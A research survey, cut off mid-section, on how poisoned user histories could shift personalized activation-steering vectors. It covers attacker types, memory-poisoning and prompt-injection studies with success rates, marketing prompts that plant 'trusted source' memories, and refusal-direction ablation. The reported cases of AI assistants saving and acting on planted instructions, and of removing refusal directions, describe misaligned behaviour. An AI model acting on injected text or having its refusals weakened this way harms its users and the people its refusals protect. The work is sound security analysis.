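# Poisoning activation steering through the user data that personalizes a language model

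## How does a user's history become a change inside the model?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it answers. An operator adds a list of numbers to the model's internal calculations. This shifts the answers toward a trait such as formality or cheerfulness without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied the technique to personalization. Their systems compute the added numbers from a user's interaction history, the stored inputs and responses from which a system infers the user's preferences. The model's answers then more closely resemble the user's own writing.

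Anyone who can write into that history may be able to influence the result. Poisoning means placing chosen entries in data that a system will later learn from or consult. Poisoned entries could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests or give it a habit its user never asked for. For that to happen, hostile text has to get into the history, the history has to change the vector's direction, and that change has to alter what the model does. Researchers have tested these steps separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of all three together. The work on personalized steering covers the last two steps, and its evidence comes from harmless tasks with ordinary users' data.

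### Activations, directions and lengths

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model revises this list in a series of layers, often a few dozen, before it outputs the next token. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) uses a model in which each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

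Such a list is a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their norms. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For example, the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have norm 5, and their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction.

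A steering vector v is a direction that the operator adds to the activation h at some layer:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α is the steering strength. The later layers use h′ in place of h. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Doubling the vector's length has the same effect as doubling α.

Researchers usually find v by comparing texts that differ in the trait of interest. Willison's *Representation Engineering* describes running pairs of prompts, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", through the model, collecting the activations, and extracting the direction that separates the two groups. Refusal of harmful requests also has such a direction, so a change meant for style could affect safety.

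All this is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level properties of text correspond to directions in activation space. The hypothesis works well enough for steering to be useful, but it is only an approximation. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. A vector's effect therefore can't be inferred from its direction alone. Hewitt constructed these vectors deliberately, so they are not evidence of how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way.

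### From past messages to one vector

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced StyleVector, the simplest of the personalized methods and a standard point of comparison for later ones. Its calculation starts from a history of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, such as a news article, and yᵢ is what the user wrote in response, such as a headline.

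1. A general-purpose model writes its own response to xᵢ. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this and treat the result as neutral: it has the content that the input calls for, without the user's manner.
2. The model that the system will steer reads xᵢ followed by the user's response, and the system records the activation of the last token at one chosen layer. Call this pᵢ. The model then reads xᵢ followed by the neutral response, which gives nᵢ. The two texts form a contrast pair. The last token is a convenient place to look because its activation can draw on everything before it.
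3. The system subtracts one activation from the other and averages over the whole history: s = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ). This average is the mean difference, and s is the user's personalization vector.
4. When the user sends a new request, the system adds the scaled vector at the same layer to each token position t of the generated text: h′ₜ = hₜ + α · s.

The norm of s is larger when the user is more consistent. The differences between the responses and the neutral ones reinforce each other when they point in the same direction, but much of the difference cancels when they don't.

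Zhang and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the mean. Logistic regression labels every pᵢ with +1 and every nᵢ with −1 and looks for the direction w that best separates the two groups. Writing aⱼ for the 2n activations and cⱼ for their labels, it minimizes

Σ log(1 + exp(−cⱼ · (aⱼ · w)))

and then divides w by its own norm. Principal component analysis looks for the direction along which the differences vary most, which is the vector v of norm 1 that maximizes

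Σ ((pᵢ − nᵢ) · v)²

Both alternatives fix the norm at 1, so the history can change only the vector's direction. The square in principal component analysis makes v and −v equivalent, and it gives an entry with an unusually large difference more weight than it would have in the mean. All three versions improved the output, and Zhang and colleagues kept the mean for its simplicity.

The developers choose the layer and the strength by testing different values on validation data. Zhang and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got the best results in the middle and later layers, from about layer 15 on. A negative strength moved the output away from the user's style and made it score below the unpersonalized model, while a very large strength made generation break down. *Fints* (2025), another personalized steering method, keeps both settings fixed once the developers have chosen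 them. In designs like these, someone who writes into the history can affect the direction and norm of s but cannot change the strength α.

Not all systems maintain that separation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a research assistant that keeps steering directions and a separate strength for each user on five preference dimensions. When the user rejects or ignores a suggestion related to a dimension, the assistant raises that dimension's strength, so feedback also controls how strongly the model is steered. The assistant stores the steering state instead of the full history, which saves space but leaves fewer entries to inspect if something goes wrong.

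StyleVector's arithmetic doesn't depend on who wrote yᵢ, so any text in the response slot counts as the user's own. Zhang and colleagues took a single user from a headline-writing benchmark, had a GPT model rewrite the user's past headlines in an exclamatory tone, and recomputed the vector. The steered model then produced a headline ending in an exclamation mark. When they rewrote the history to remove colons, the colon disappeared from the output. They offer this as evidence that the vector encodes style. It is also the most direct evidence in this literature that editing a user's history changes the model's answers, though it covers only one user and changes in punctuation.

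The vector can capture content as well as style, because the subtraction removes only what the user's response and the neutral response have in common. Zhang and colleagues concede that it may separate the two imperfectly. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the topics and lengths of the texts in users' histories. Performance fell less with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of mostly zero values, than with ordinary vectors. Its system, GLASS, averages such features over all of a user's responses and adds a second vector for the type of request. The leak of content into the vector is useful to an attacker, because anything that consistently distinguishes the history entries from neutral text can end up there, including their subject matter.

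### Choosing which parts of the history count

StyleVector gives every entry the same weight. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *SteerX* that much of what people write is boilerplate and reveals nothing about their preferences. They apply their remedy to two kinds of vector, which act in different places.

A style vector is what StyleVector computes: an average difference between activations, prepared in advance. An influence vector is a difference between logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token at the very end of its calculation. The system runs the current request once with the user's history in the prompt and once without it, and adds the difference back on top:

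steered logits = logits with history + λ · (logits with history − logits without)

The number λ sets how strongly the system amplifies the history's effect. An influence vector does not change the model's middle layers, and the system must compute it again for each request. With this method, a planted entry would act twice, once as ordinary text in the prompt and once through the amplification. The main concern here is attacks on the style vector, which work through activations.

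SteerX is a filter that runs before either calculation. For each token in a past entry, it compares the probability the model assigns to that token given the user's other entries with the probability it assigns given no history. It keeps tokens whose log-probability rises by more than a threshold when the other entries are included. A language model then turns these tokens into a short description of the user's style, which the system uses when it computes the vector.

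Zhao and colleagues built the filter to improve quality and report no tests on planted text. It keeps tokens that agree with the rest of the user's history, so a single odd entry would probably lose most of its tokens. Several similar planted entries, however, could agree with one another enough to pass the filter.

Du and colleagues argue that one person's preferences differ from query to query. Their system, FleetPilot (2026), therefore replaces the single average with a dictionary of vectors for each user and picks from it when answering each query.

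The contrast pairs also differ. For a past query Xᵢ with its recorded response Yᵢ, FleetPilot builds two prompts, one with related entries from the same user's history and one with entries sampled from other users' histories. Both end with the same query and response, so any difference in the activations comes from the history entries. The system averages the activations over the response tokens for each prompt and subtracts one average from the other. It does this at two points within a layer, first after the attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and then at the output of the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Each past interaction yields two vectors, which are stored under a key that a separate text encoder computes from the first prompt.

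When a new query arrives, the system scores every key against it, takes the K best matches, and averages their vectors. It adds the attention vector first, so the feed-forward step runs on the altered activation, and then adds the feed-forward vector. Each vector is scaled by its own strength. The system also keeps retrieved text from the history in the prompt, so steering supplements ordinary retrieval.

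Du and colleagues do not claim that every vector isolates a preference, since the topic, length and factual content of the two contexts may all contribute to the difference.

This design changes how much weight a planted entry has. In StyleVector, each entry has a weight of 1/n, where n is the length of the history. In FleetPilot, a retrieved entry has a weight of 1/K, however long the history is, and an entry on an unusual topic may have no effect until the user asks a matching question. A planted entry could also serve as context when the system computes vectors for the user's genuine entries. And because the contrasting contexts come from other people, text from one account is subtracted in the calculation for another. GLASS also draws its negative examples from other users. Neither paper examines whether a stranger could exploit this, and any one account would probably have little effect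 under random sampling from a large population.

### What the methods gain, and where they fail

The two main alternatives to personalized steering are retrieval, which puts relevant past texts into the prompt, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the operator trains separately for each user. The usual benchmarks, LaMP and LongLaMP, hold back some of a user's texts and test how well the system reproduces them. The standard scores, ROUGE and METEOR, measure how much the system's wording overlaps with what the user wrote.

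In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, StyleVector beat the unpersonalized model by about 8 percent on average, but the gain ranged from 0.2 percent for paper abstracts to 25.8 percent for paper titles on one ROUGE score. Retrieval produced worse titles than the unpersonalized model. StyleVector's savings over an adapter were clearer. It stores 0.01 megabytes per user, while an adapter takes 17. For the headline task, preparing a user's vector took about 22 seconds, compared with 123 for training the adapter, and answering a query took 10 seconds instead of 26. Retrieval needed about a second of preparation and answered fastest where histories were short.

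StyleVector did less well in later comparisons. Chen and colleagues, using the newer Llama 3, found that ordinary fine-tuning beat it on paper titles, with a ROUGE score of 0.462 against 0.451, while GLASS reached 0.488. In SteerX's tests on film and television reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, retrieved text raised the METEOR score from 0.191 to 0.209. The style vector scored 0.210 without the filter and 0.214 with it, while influence vectors scored 0.217 and 0.224.

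Du and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 200 users per task. In the third task, the model must choose the right web function for a user's request and fill in its settings. For every method in the table except the first, the prompt also included examples from the user's history.

| Method | Headlines (ROUGE-1) | Abstracts (ROUGE-1) | Web functions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.143 | 0.350 | 60.2% |
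| Five past examples in the prompt | 0.167 | 0.377 | 83.3% |
| Per-user adapter (OPPU) | 0.178 | 0.385 | 83.9% |
| StyleVector, mean difference | 0.169 | 0.379 | 81.4% |
| FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement on web functions comes from putting examples in the prompt. FleetPilot adds about two percentage points, and StyleVector subtracts two. An operator who judged steering too risky could use retrieved text instead, with a modest loss in quality, though attackers can poison retrieved text too.

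FleetPilot also needs less than a megabyte per user, compared with about 18 for an adapter, and it lengthened the time for 200 requests by only 6 to 16 percent. It works for people with little history, too. With about six past entries per user, it scored 0.392 on abstracts, compared with 0.376 for the adapter. But relying on so few entries raises a security concern, since one planted entry among six is a large share of the evidence.

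Steering also fails in ways that these benchmark averages don't show. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 stylistic vectors on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They built the vectors from generated examples of each trait, not from any user's history, so their results concern steering toward preferences in general. The vectors worked well in both models for bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone, but not for rhyme, screenplay format or third-person narration, perhaps because such traits affect some parts of a text much more than others.

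Subbiah and colleagues found that a vector that worked on the short questions used to extract it often had less effect when they asked for a summary or an email. Combining vectors weakened their effects more. When they combined two, the average expression of each trait fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method of combination. The methods that kept the text coherent divided each vector by its norm before averaging. When they combined four, most methods left the traits barely visible or absent.

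The same unreliability would hamper an attacker who wants one particular trait, but it protects less against side effects. A vector that fails to produce rhyme can still disrupt the model in other ways, and in these experiments it sometimes made the output incoherent.

### Where steering is in use

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only people who run a model themselves, or the company that hosts it, can apply it directly. Hobbyists already do this with llama.cpp, a program that runs open-weight models on a personal computer. It accepts steering vectors, known there as control vectors, and the manual that Debian distributes lists options to load several of them, scale each one and choose the layers. A companion tool, *cvector-generator*, makes new vectors. *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, a public collection on Hugging Face, has ready-made files for fiction, including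 some for darker stories. In all these cases a person picks a file and loads it, and the user's history plays no part.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered steering commercially through an interface called Ember and named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among its early users. Customers adjusted features that Goodfire had found with sparse autoencoders. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in a notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated the demonstration and the programming interface.

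The closest thing to a personalized product is a prototype from Google's augmented-reality group. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) gave 14 people chatbots that steer along dimensions such as budget versus luxury. One version has a slider, another first asks the user to compare sample answers, and a third adjusts the steering strength in the background according to how satisfied the user's messages seem. The steered chatbots matched people's stated preferences better than prompting alone did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.11), but the sample was too small for firm conclusions. All users share the same vectors, and only the strength is personalized. Bo and colleagues mention building vectors from a user's own data as a future possibility.

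As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced a product that computes steering vectors from individual users' histories, but the technical obstacles are shrinking. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that lets each request have its own steering vector, layers and strength in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users at once. Staff at the social platform Xiaohongshu worked on FleetPilot, and staff at Xiaomi worked on GLASS. Both companies have many users whose histories could be used to compute the vectors.

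## How could hostile text get into a user's history, and who would gain?

Four kinds of people could write into the history behind a personalization vector: the user, an outsider whose document or web page the assistant reads, someone else with access to the user's account, and another customer of the same service. Their influence depends on which part of a history entry they can reach. In StyleVector, both halves of a contrast pair contain the past input xᵢ, so much of its contribution cancels in the subtraction. Text in the response slot doesn't cancel, so an attacker has to put text there or influence whoever fills it.

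### A user who wants fewer refusals

The user has the easiest access. In the benchmarks, a history consists of headlines, reviews or abstracts that the user wrote, so the user controls every response in it. A chat product might instead store model-written answers that the user accepted, which would give the user less direct control. On a hosted service the user sees only the model's outputs, but if the service runs an open-weight model, the user could download a copy and study it. A user who poisons their own history wants answers that the model would normally refuse to give. The harm falls on the provider and on the people the user targets with those answers.

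A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, would be simpler for such a user because it requires no tampering with a history. In principle, a poisoned vector has two advantages over a jailbreak. The system applies the vector to every answer until it computes a new one, while a jailbreak has to succeed again in each conversation. The prompt also contains nothing unusual, so a filter that looks for the marks of a jailbreak, such as elaborate role-play, would find only a plain question.

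However, a filter that checks what the user is asking for would catch a plain harmful question more easily than a disguised one. A filter that checks the model's answers works the same way whether a prompt or a vector produced them. The poisoned entries also stay in the provider's records under the user's name. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can load a steering vector directly or change the weights, and has no reason to poison a history. A malicious user would therefore benefit from the vector mainly on a hosted model whose provider screens prompts for jailbreaks and does little else. Someone who needs only one answer gains nothing from it as long as some jailbreak still works.

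The other attackers usually aren't present when the victim types a request, so they can't add a jailbreak to it. They need an attack that persists in the user's history.

### An outsider whose text the assistant reads

Assistants read web pages, emails and documents that their users didn't write. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in such a text, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Outsiders can't write to the user's history themselves, so they depend on the system to copy their text into it.

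Researchers who study memory poisoning assume that this attacker knows little about the system. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give the attacker no access to the model's weights, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the user's stored memories. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, assume that the attacker doesn't even know which model the assistant runs on. Attackers vary more in what they know about the victim. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, distinguish colleagues and contractors, who know the victim's projects and co-workers, from strangers, who have only public information. Either group could try to cause errors, extract private information, or make the assistant secretly report on the user's activities or act outside its remit, and in each case the main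 victim is the user.

Weaker refusals are not on that list, and in an ordinary chat they would be of little benefit to an outsider, because most users never make a harmful request. They could matter if the assistant works as an agent, using tools to send emails or run programs. A refusal may then be all that stops the assistant from following a planted instruction to, for example, forward private files. The victim could also be someone whom refusals protect, such as a teenager in distress. Most outsiders would probably gain more from instilling an unwanted behaviour, such as a preference for one company's products.

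Hostile text also reaches a vector less directly than it reaches a memory. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a poisoned web page. The page is part of the input, so it appears in both halves of the contrast pair, and the model that writes the neutral response also receives it. If the planted text changes both responses in the same way, most of the change cancels out. The planted text affects the vector more if it changes only the stored response, for example because the user's assistant follows the planted instruction and the neutral model doesn't. Users can also add hostile text to their own history by pasting in passages without knowing what they contain.

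### Someone using the victim's account

Another person can use a stolen password, an unlocked laptop or a shared family account to write entries that the system attributes to the user, and may be able to fill the response slot directly. They can often read the existing history too, which lets them imitate the user's topics and style. They know no more about the model than the user does. They may want to mislead, embarrass or endanger the user, and the harm can spread to people who rely on the user's work.

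An intruder in a user's account can do a lot of damage without altering a steering vector, for instance by reading old conversations. Poisoning would add an effect that outlasts the intrusion, because the planted entries and the vector computed from them remain after the user changes the password. Provenance, the record of which channel or author a piece of data came from, is little help because the entries arrived through the user's own channel.

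There is little evidence on this attacker. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, mention account hijacking as a way to attack systems that keep each user's memory separate, but their experiments use a shared memory. Torres and colleagues assume that accounts are secure, and Dash and colleagues leave out attackers who act as users.

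### Another user of the same service

Some systems pool what their users write. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of workplace assistants in chat programs such as Slack, where one agent serves a whole channel and builds its memory from everyone's messages. Any member of the channel, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can write to that memory. This attacker knows the other members and their work but has no special knowledge of the model, and wants to change what the assistant tells them. If a steering vector were computed by averaging over the channel's history, the attacker's messages would contribute to that average.

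Other systems keep users' histories separate but compare them. GLASS, like FleetPilot, subtracts activations that depend on other users' text. Chen and colleagues put randomly chosen examples from other users in the prompt, have the model answer one of the user's past requests, and subtract the activations of that answer. They drop the comparison if the other users' examples bring the model's answer closer to the user's real writing than the user's own examples do. This check removes noisy comparisons, but a hostile example would probably pass it, because such an example is unlikely to make the model write more like the user.

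Subtraction also reverses the effect of a stranger's text. If that text makes the model more likely to refuse, subtracting it would push other people's vectors toward fewer refusals. Such text might look responsible. Nobody appears to have tested this attack. The attacker couldn't choose the victims, so the most likely motive is to damage the service as a whole.

### How often hostile text reaches stored memory

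The first step in the attack is to get hostile text into a stored record. The closest evidence on this step comes from assistants with a memory feature, which save notes about a user or a task and add them to the prompt in later conversations.

In MINJA, an early attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory bank all users share. Just by sending queries, the attacker gets the agent to store records with faulty reasoning, such as one that makes it look up the wrong patient's prescription. The researchers tested the attack on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a general question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2 percent of the malicious records entered memory, and 76.8 percent of the attacks produced the faulty reasoning when a victim later asked a question.

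Those agents stored whole records, while many newer memory systems extract what seems important and rewrite it. Wang and colleagues tried MINJA on three of these newer systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, and it succeeded only 1 to 26 percent of the time. The test was hard because memory already held 2,000 harmless entries and each attack generally used one poisoned entry.

Their own attack, MemPoison, ties the false information to a trigger, a short string that resembles a name. Language models tend to copy names unchanged when they summarize, so the trigger usually survives. The attack succeeded in 77 to 95 percent of cases across the three memory systems and three kinds of assistant (personal, medical and financial). These rates apply only to later requests that contain the trigger, so the attacker has to get it into a document that the assistant reads at that point, or find a phrase that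 the victim is likely to type.

Pulipaka and colleagues ran the most informative test of attacks by an outside author. They paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and computer code, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. Of the 700 pairs, 500 concerned the user's supposed preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner, and 200 concerned actions for the assistant to take. The user only asked the assistant to work with the document. In one set-up, the assistant's model saved memories itself, using a memory tool. In the other, a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the system saved a memory with the attacker's intended meaning, as judged by another language model.

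| Model | Preferences and behaviour, model saves | Preferences and behaviour, separate program saves | Actions, model saves | Actions, separate program saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

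Claude more often refused openly to save the planted memory, while other models that resisted tended to ignore it silently. The model explains only part of the difference in rates, because GPT-5.5's rate fell when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with the document format and memory tools of the Claude or Gemini set-up. They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in their experiments, so these figures show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

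Torres and colleagues report a similarly high figure from a simulated office where an assistant handles email and calendar invitations. They combined five memory designs with four language models and sent each combination hostile messages in 16 scenarios, such as an email falsely announcing that a colleague has a new address. About 98 percent of the hostile messages entered memory, mainly because most of these assistants save some version of everything they receive. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform messages more heavily before saving them, fell below 100 percent.

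Rates are lower where the assistant is choosier. Dash and colleagues compared two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, in 3,240 test cases. They identify four ways in which text gets into an agent's memory:

- a direct command to save something;
- a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful;
- the summary that an agent makes when a conversation grows too long or ends;
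- the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Attacks through these routes succeeded in 34 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 67 percent on Hermes, which saves more freely. The gap was widest for false statements presented as ordinary facts, with no command to save them, which succeeded in 8 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 65 percent on Hermes. The experiment used only one model, so these results are better evidence about the two programs than about language models in general. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

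The summary may be the most relevant of the four routes for steering. A system that computed its vectors from summaries would take in whatever the summaries kept, and Dash and colleagues found that repeating a claim across several sources helps it survive summarization. This attack worked in 45 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 85 percent on Hermes. Repetition would also help an attacker if the system computed its vectors by averaging.

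### Whether the stored text changes later answers

For a memory attack to work, the system has to retrieve the saved memory later, and the model has to act on it. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, both depended on the subject of the later conversation. A memory manager retrieved the false memory 90 to 98 percent of the time when the user asked about something related to it, and 3 to 18 percent of the time when the user asked about something unrelated. Once the memory was in the prompt of a related conversation, it affected 42 to 85 percent of conversations about preferences and behaviour and 60 to 89 percent of agent tasks. It affected 0 to 6 percent of unrelated conversations about preferences and behaviour.

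The attacks on preferences and behaviour succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations, depending on the model. For agent tasks, the range was 3 to 66 percent. In unrelated conversations and tasks, the success rate was at most 5 percent for every model. These rates cover every step from the document to the later answer.

The effect of a poisoned memory also depends on how the program loads it. Hermes puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks in memory only when the agent decides to search. Dash and colleagues found that 65 percent of the poisoned memories already in place influenced a later session on Hermes, compared with 17 percent on OpenClaw. A steering vector added to every answer resembles the Hermes design because it takes effect without a search. In the simulated office, about 60 percent of attacks changed what the assistant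 did.

These experiments mostly check only one later conversation. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows agents over much longer periods. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each sequence, one early tool result contains hostile text, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks while saving new memories. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. A run counts as affected if the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

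| Memory system | Hostile text saved | Runs affected | Runs affected, text tuned to the memory system | Runs affected after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99% | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Memora | 98% | 39% | 67% | 45% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 99% | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 15% | 40% | 22% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because its sequences mix all four kinds of work and follow about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. Yang and colleagues compared these sequences with and without the harmless history. In every system, the history reduced both retrieval of the hostile text and the share of later tasks affected. With Letta, retrieval fell from 56 to 8 percent of later tasks. Even in Memora, where 45 percent of runs were affected at some point, the attacker's aim showed up in only about 5 percent of individual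 tasks.

They also saw the poison spread in all five memory systems. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record then supports the instruction the next time. Personalized steering could have the same weakness if the system adds its own steered answers to the history and later computes a new vector from them. StyleVector avoids this as long as the history contains only what the user wrote.

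### Companies that already plant text

The clearest case outside the laboratory involves advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 31 companies using 50 different prompts to try to influence what assistants remember. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and security. Most of the prompts were attached to "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy.

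All of these were real businesses. Free software produces such buttons, so the method is easy to copy. Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many succeeded. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Still, the finding shows that companies that want recommendations have a motive to do this today, though it gives no sign that anyone is seeking weaker refusals.

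When the user clicks the link, the hostile text arrives as the user's own message rather than in a document that the system could mark as foreign. A personalization system that learned from users' messages would treat it as something the user wrote, and a provenance record would reinforce the mistake unless it also noted that a link had supplied the text. StyleVector in its published form would be less exposed, since a request for a summary belongs in the input slot.

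### A poisoned memory and a poisoned vector

A poisoned memory influences the model as text, because the system saves a sentence and later puts it back into the prompt. A personalization vector contains only an average of activation differences, not the sentences themselves.

This rules out many of the aims in the memory studies. An average of activations can't reliably carry a colleague's false email address or the number of another patient's file, and MemPoison's trigger would lose the exact wording it depends on. Broader tendencies, such as an enthusiastic tone or a readiness to agree, are more likely to come through. Subject matter may too, because the subtraction doesn't remove all the content. A company that fills a history with praise for its products might therefore get a model that sounds more promotional, but probably not one that reliably names the company.

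The number of entries that an attacker needs also differs. A memory system retrieves individual entries, so one is enough if it matches the user's question. Wang and colleagues placed a single poisoned entry among as many as 7,000 harmless ones, and the system still retrieved it for more than 95 percent of requests with the trigger. In StyleVector, that entry would have a weight of about 1 in 7,000 and would barely move the average unless its activation difference were enormous. Users with long histories are therefore better protected than new users, whose few entries each have more weight.

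If hostile text did shift a steering vector, though, it would affect more conversations than a false memory would. A false memory about travel plans rarely affects a conversation about cooking. StyleVector adds the same vector to every token of every answer, so a shift toward compliance would be present whenever the user asked something dangerous. FleetPilot falls between the two because it chooses vectors to suit each request and also keeps retrieved text in the prompt, where a planted entry could work as an ordinary poisoned memory.

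The model also has less opportunity to resist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to save a planted memory after reading the text and treating it as suspicious. StyleVector also runs each entry through the model, but only to record the activations, so the model produces no answer in which it could refuse. The activations may still contain some sign of the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models and could distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones with high accuracy, especially in the middle and later layers. Zhang and colleagues found steering most effective in roughly the same part of the network. But the difference between poisoned and clean documents may reflect only that the poisoned text contains an instruction, so it wouldn't necessarily push a model toward the attacker's goal.

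Finally, a user can check a memory more easily than a vector. Microsoft advises people to open their assistant's list of saved memories and delete anything they don't recognize. A user can't check a vector this way, because it is a list of several thousand numbers. They could look through the history instead, if the service keeps and shows it, but deleting a bad entry would help only after the system recomputed the vector.

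## Why can a shift meant for style weaken refusals?

A steering vector changes the same activations that determine whether a model refuses. A vector meant for style can therefore make the model more or less likely to answer harmful requests, even if nobody intended this. Several groups have measured this side effect with vectors for character traits, output formats and topics. None of them computed a vector from a user's history, so their results apply only to the last step of the attack, in which a changed vector changes the model's behavior.

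### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues described a simple way to locate refusal inside a model, in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They run the model on harmful instructions and on the same number of harmless ones, and record the activation of the last token each time. At that point the model has read the whole request but hasn't begun its answer. Subtracting one average from the other gives the refusal direction:

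r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This is a mean difference like StyleVector's, but it compares requests instead of pieces of writing. Each layer gives a different candidate, so researchers have to choose one. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure, computing the candidates from 128 instructions of each kind and comparing them on 32 of each. They kept the candidate whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to barely change the model's answers to them.

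Removing a direction, or ablation, means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. If r̂ is the refusal direction divided by its own norm, then

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. So the direction affects whether a model refuses, rather than merely accompanying refusal.

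A simplified picture from Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, helps explain how a style vector could do the same by accident. Suppose a model refuses whenever h · w, the activation's score along some direction w of norm 1, is above a threshold. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score by

α (v · w) = α · ‖v‖ · cos θ

where ‖v‖ is the norm of v and cos θ is the cosine similarity between v and w. A vector at right angles to w leaves the score alone. A vector with norm 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 lowers the score by 2 at a strength of 1. The model would still refuse a request that scored far above the threshold, but it would now answer one that was just above it. If a jailbreak had already lowered the score, a small push from the vector could be enough.

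Li and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one by Wollschläger and colleagues and one by Pan and colleagues, which argue that several directions, rather than one, control refusal in real models. Wollschläger and colleagues describe cones, each made up of a few directions and all their mixtures. If so, a style vector could be at right angles to the measured refusal direction and still overlap with another direction that controls refusal.

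Refusals also depend on who seems to be asking. *Who's Asking?*, a 2024 paper on user personas by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, showed that steering with personas brought out harmful behaviour more effectively than prompting did, according to Xiong and colleagues. A vector computed from someone's history may carry similar information, because the content that leaks into it could include hints about the person's job or interests.

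### Nine traits in six models

Li and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich made the most systematic study of the side effect. They steered six open models: Llama 2 and Gemma, with 7 billion parameters each, and four versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 to 32 billion. For each model they computed nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), openness and a survival instinct. Each contrast pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and each vector was the mean difference in activations at that letter.

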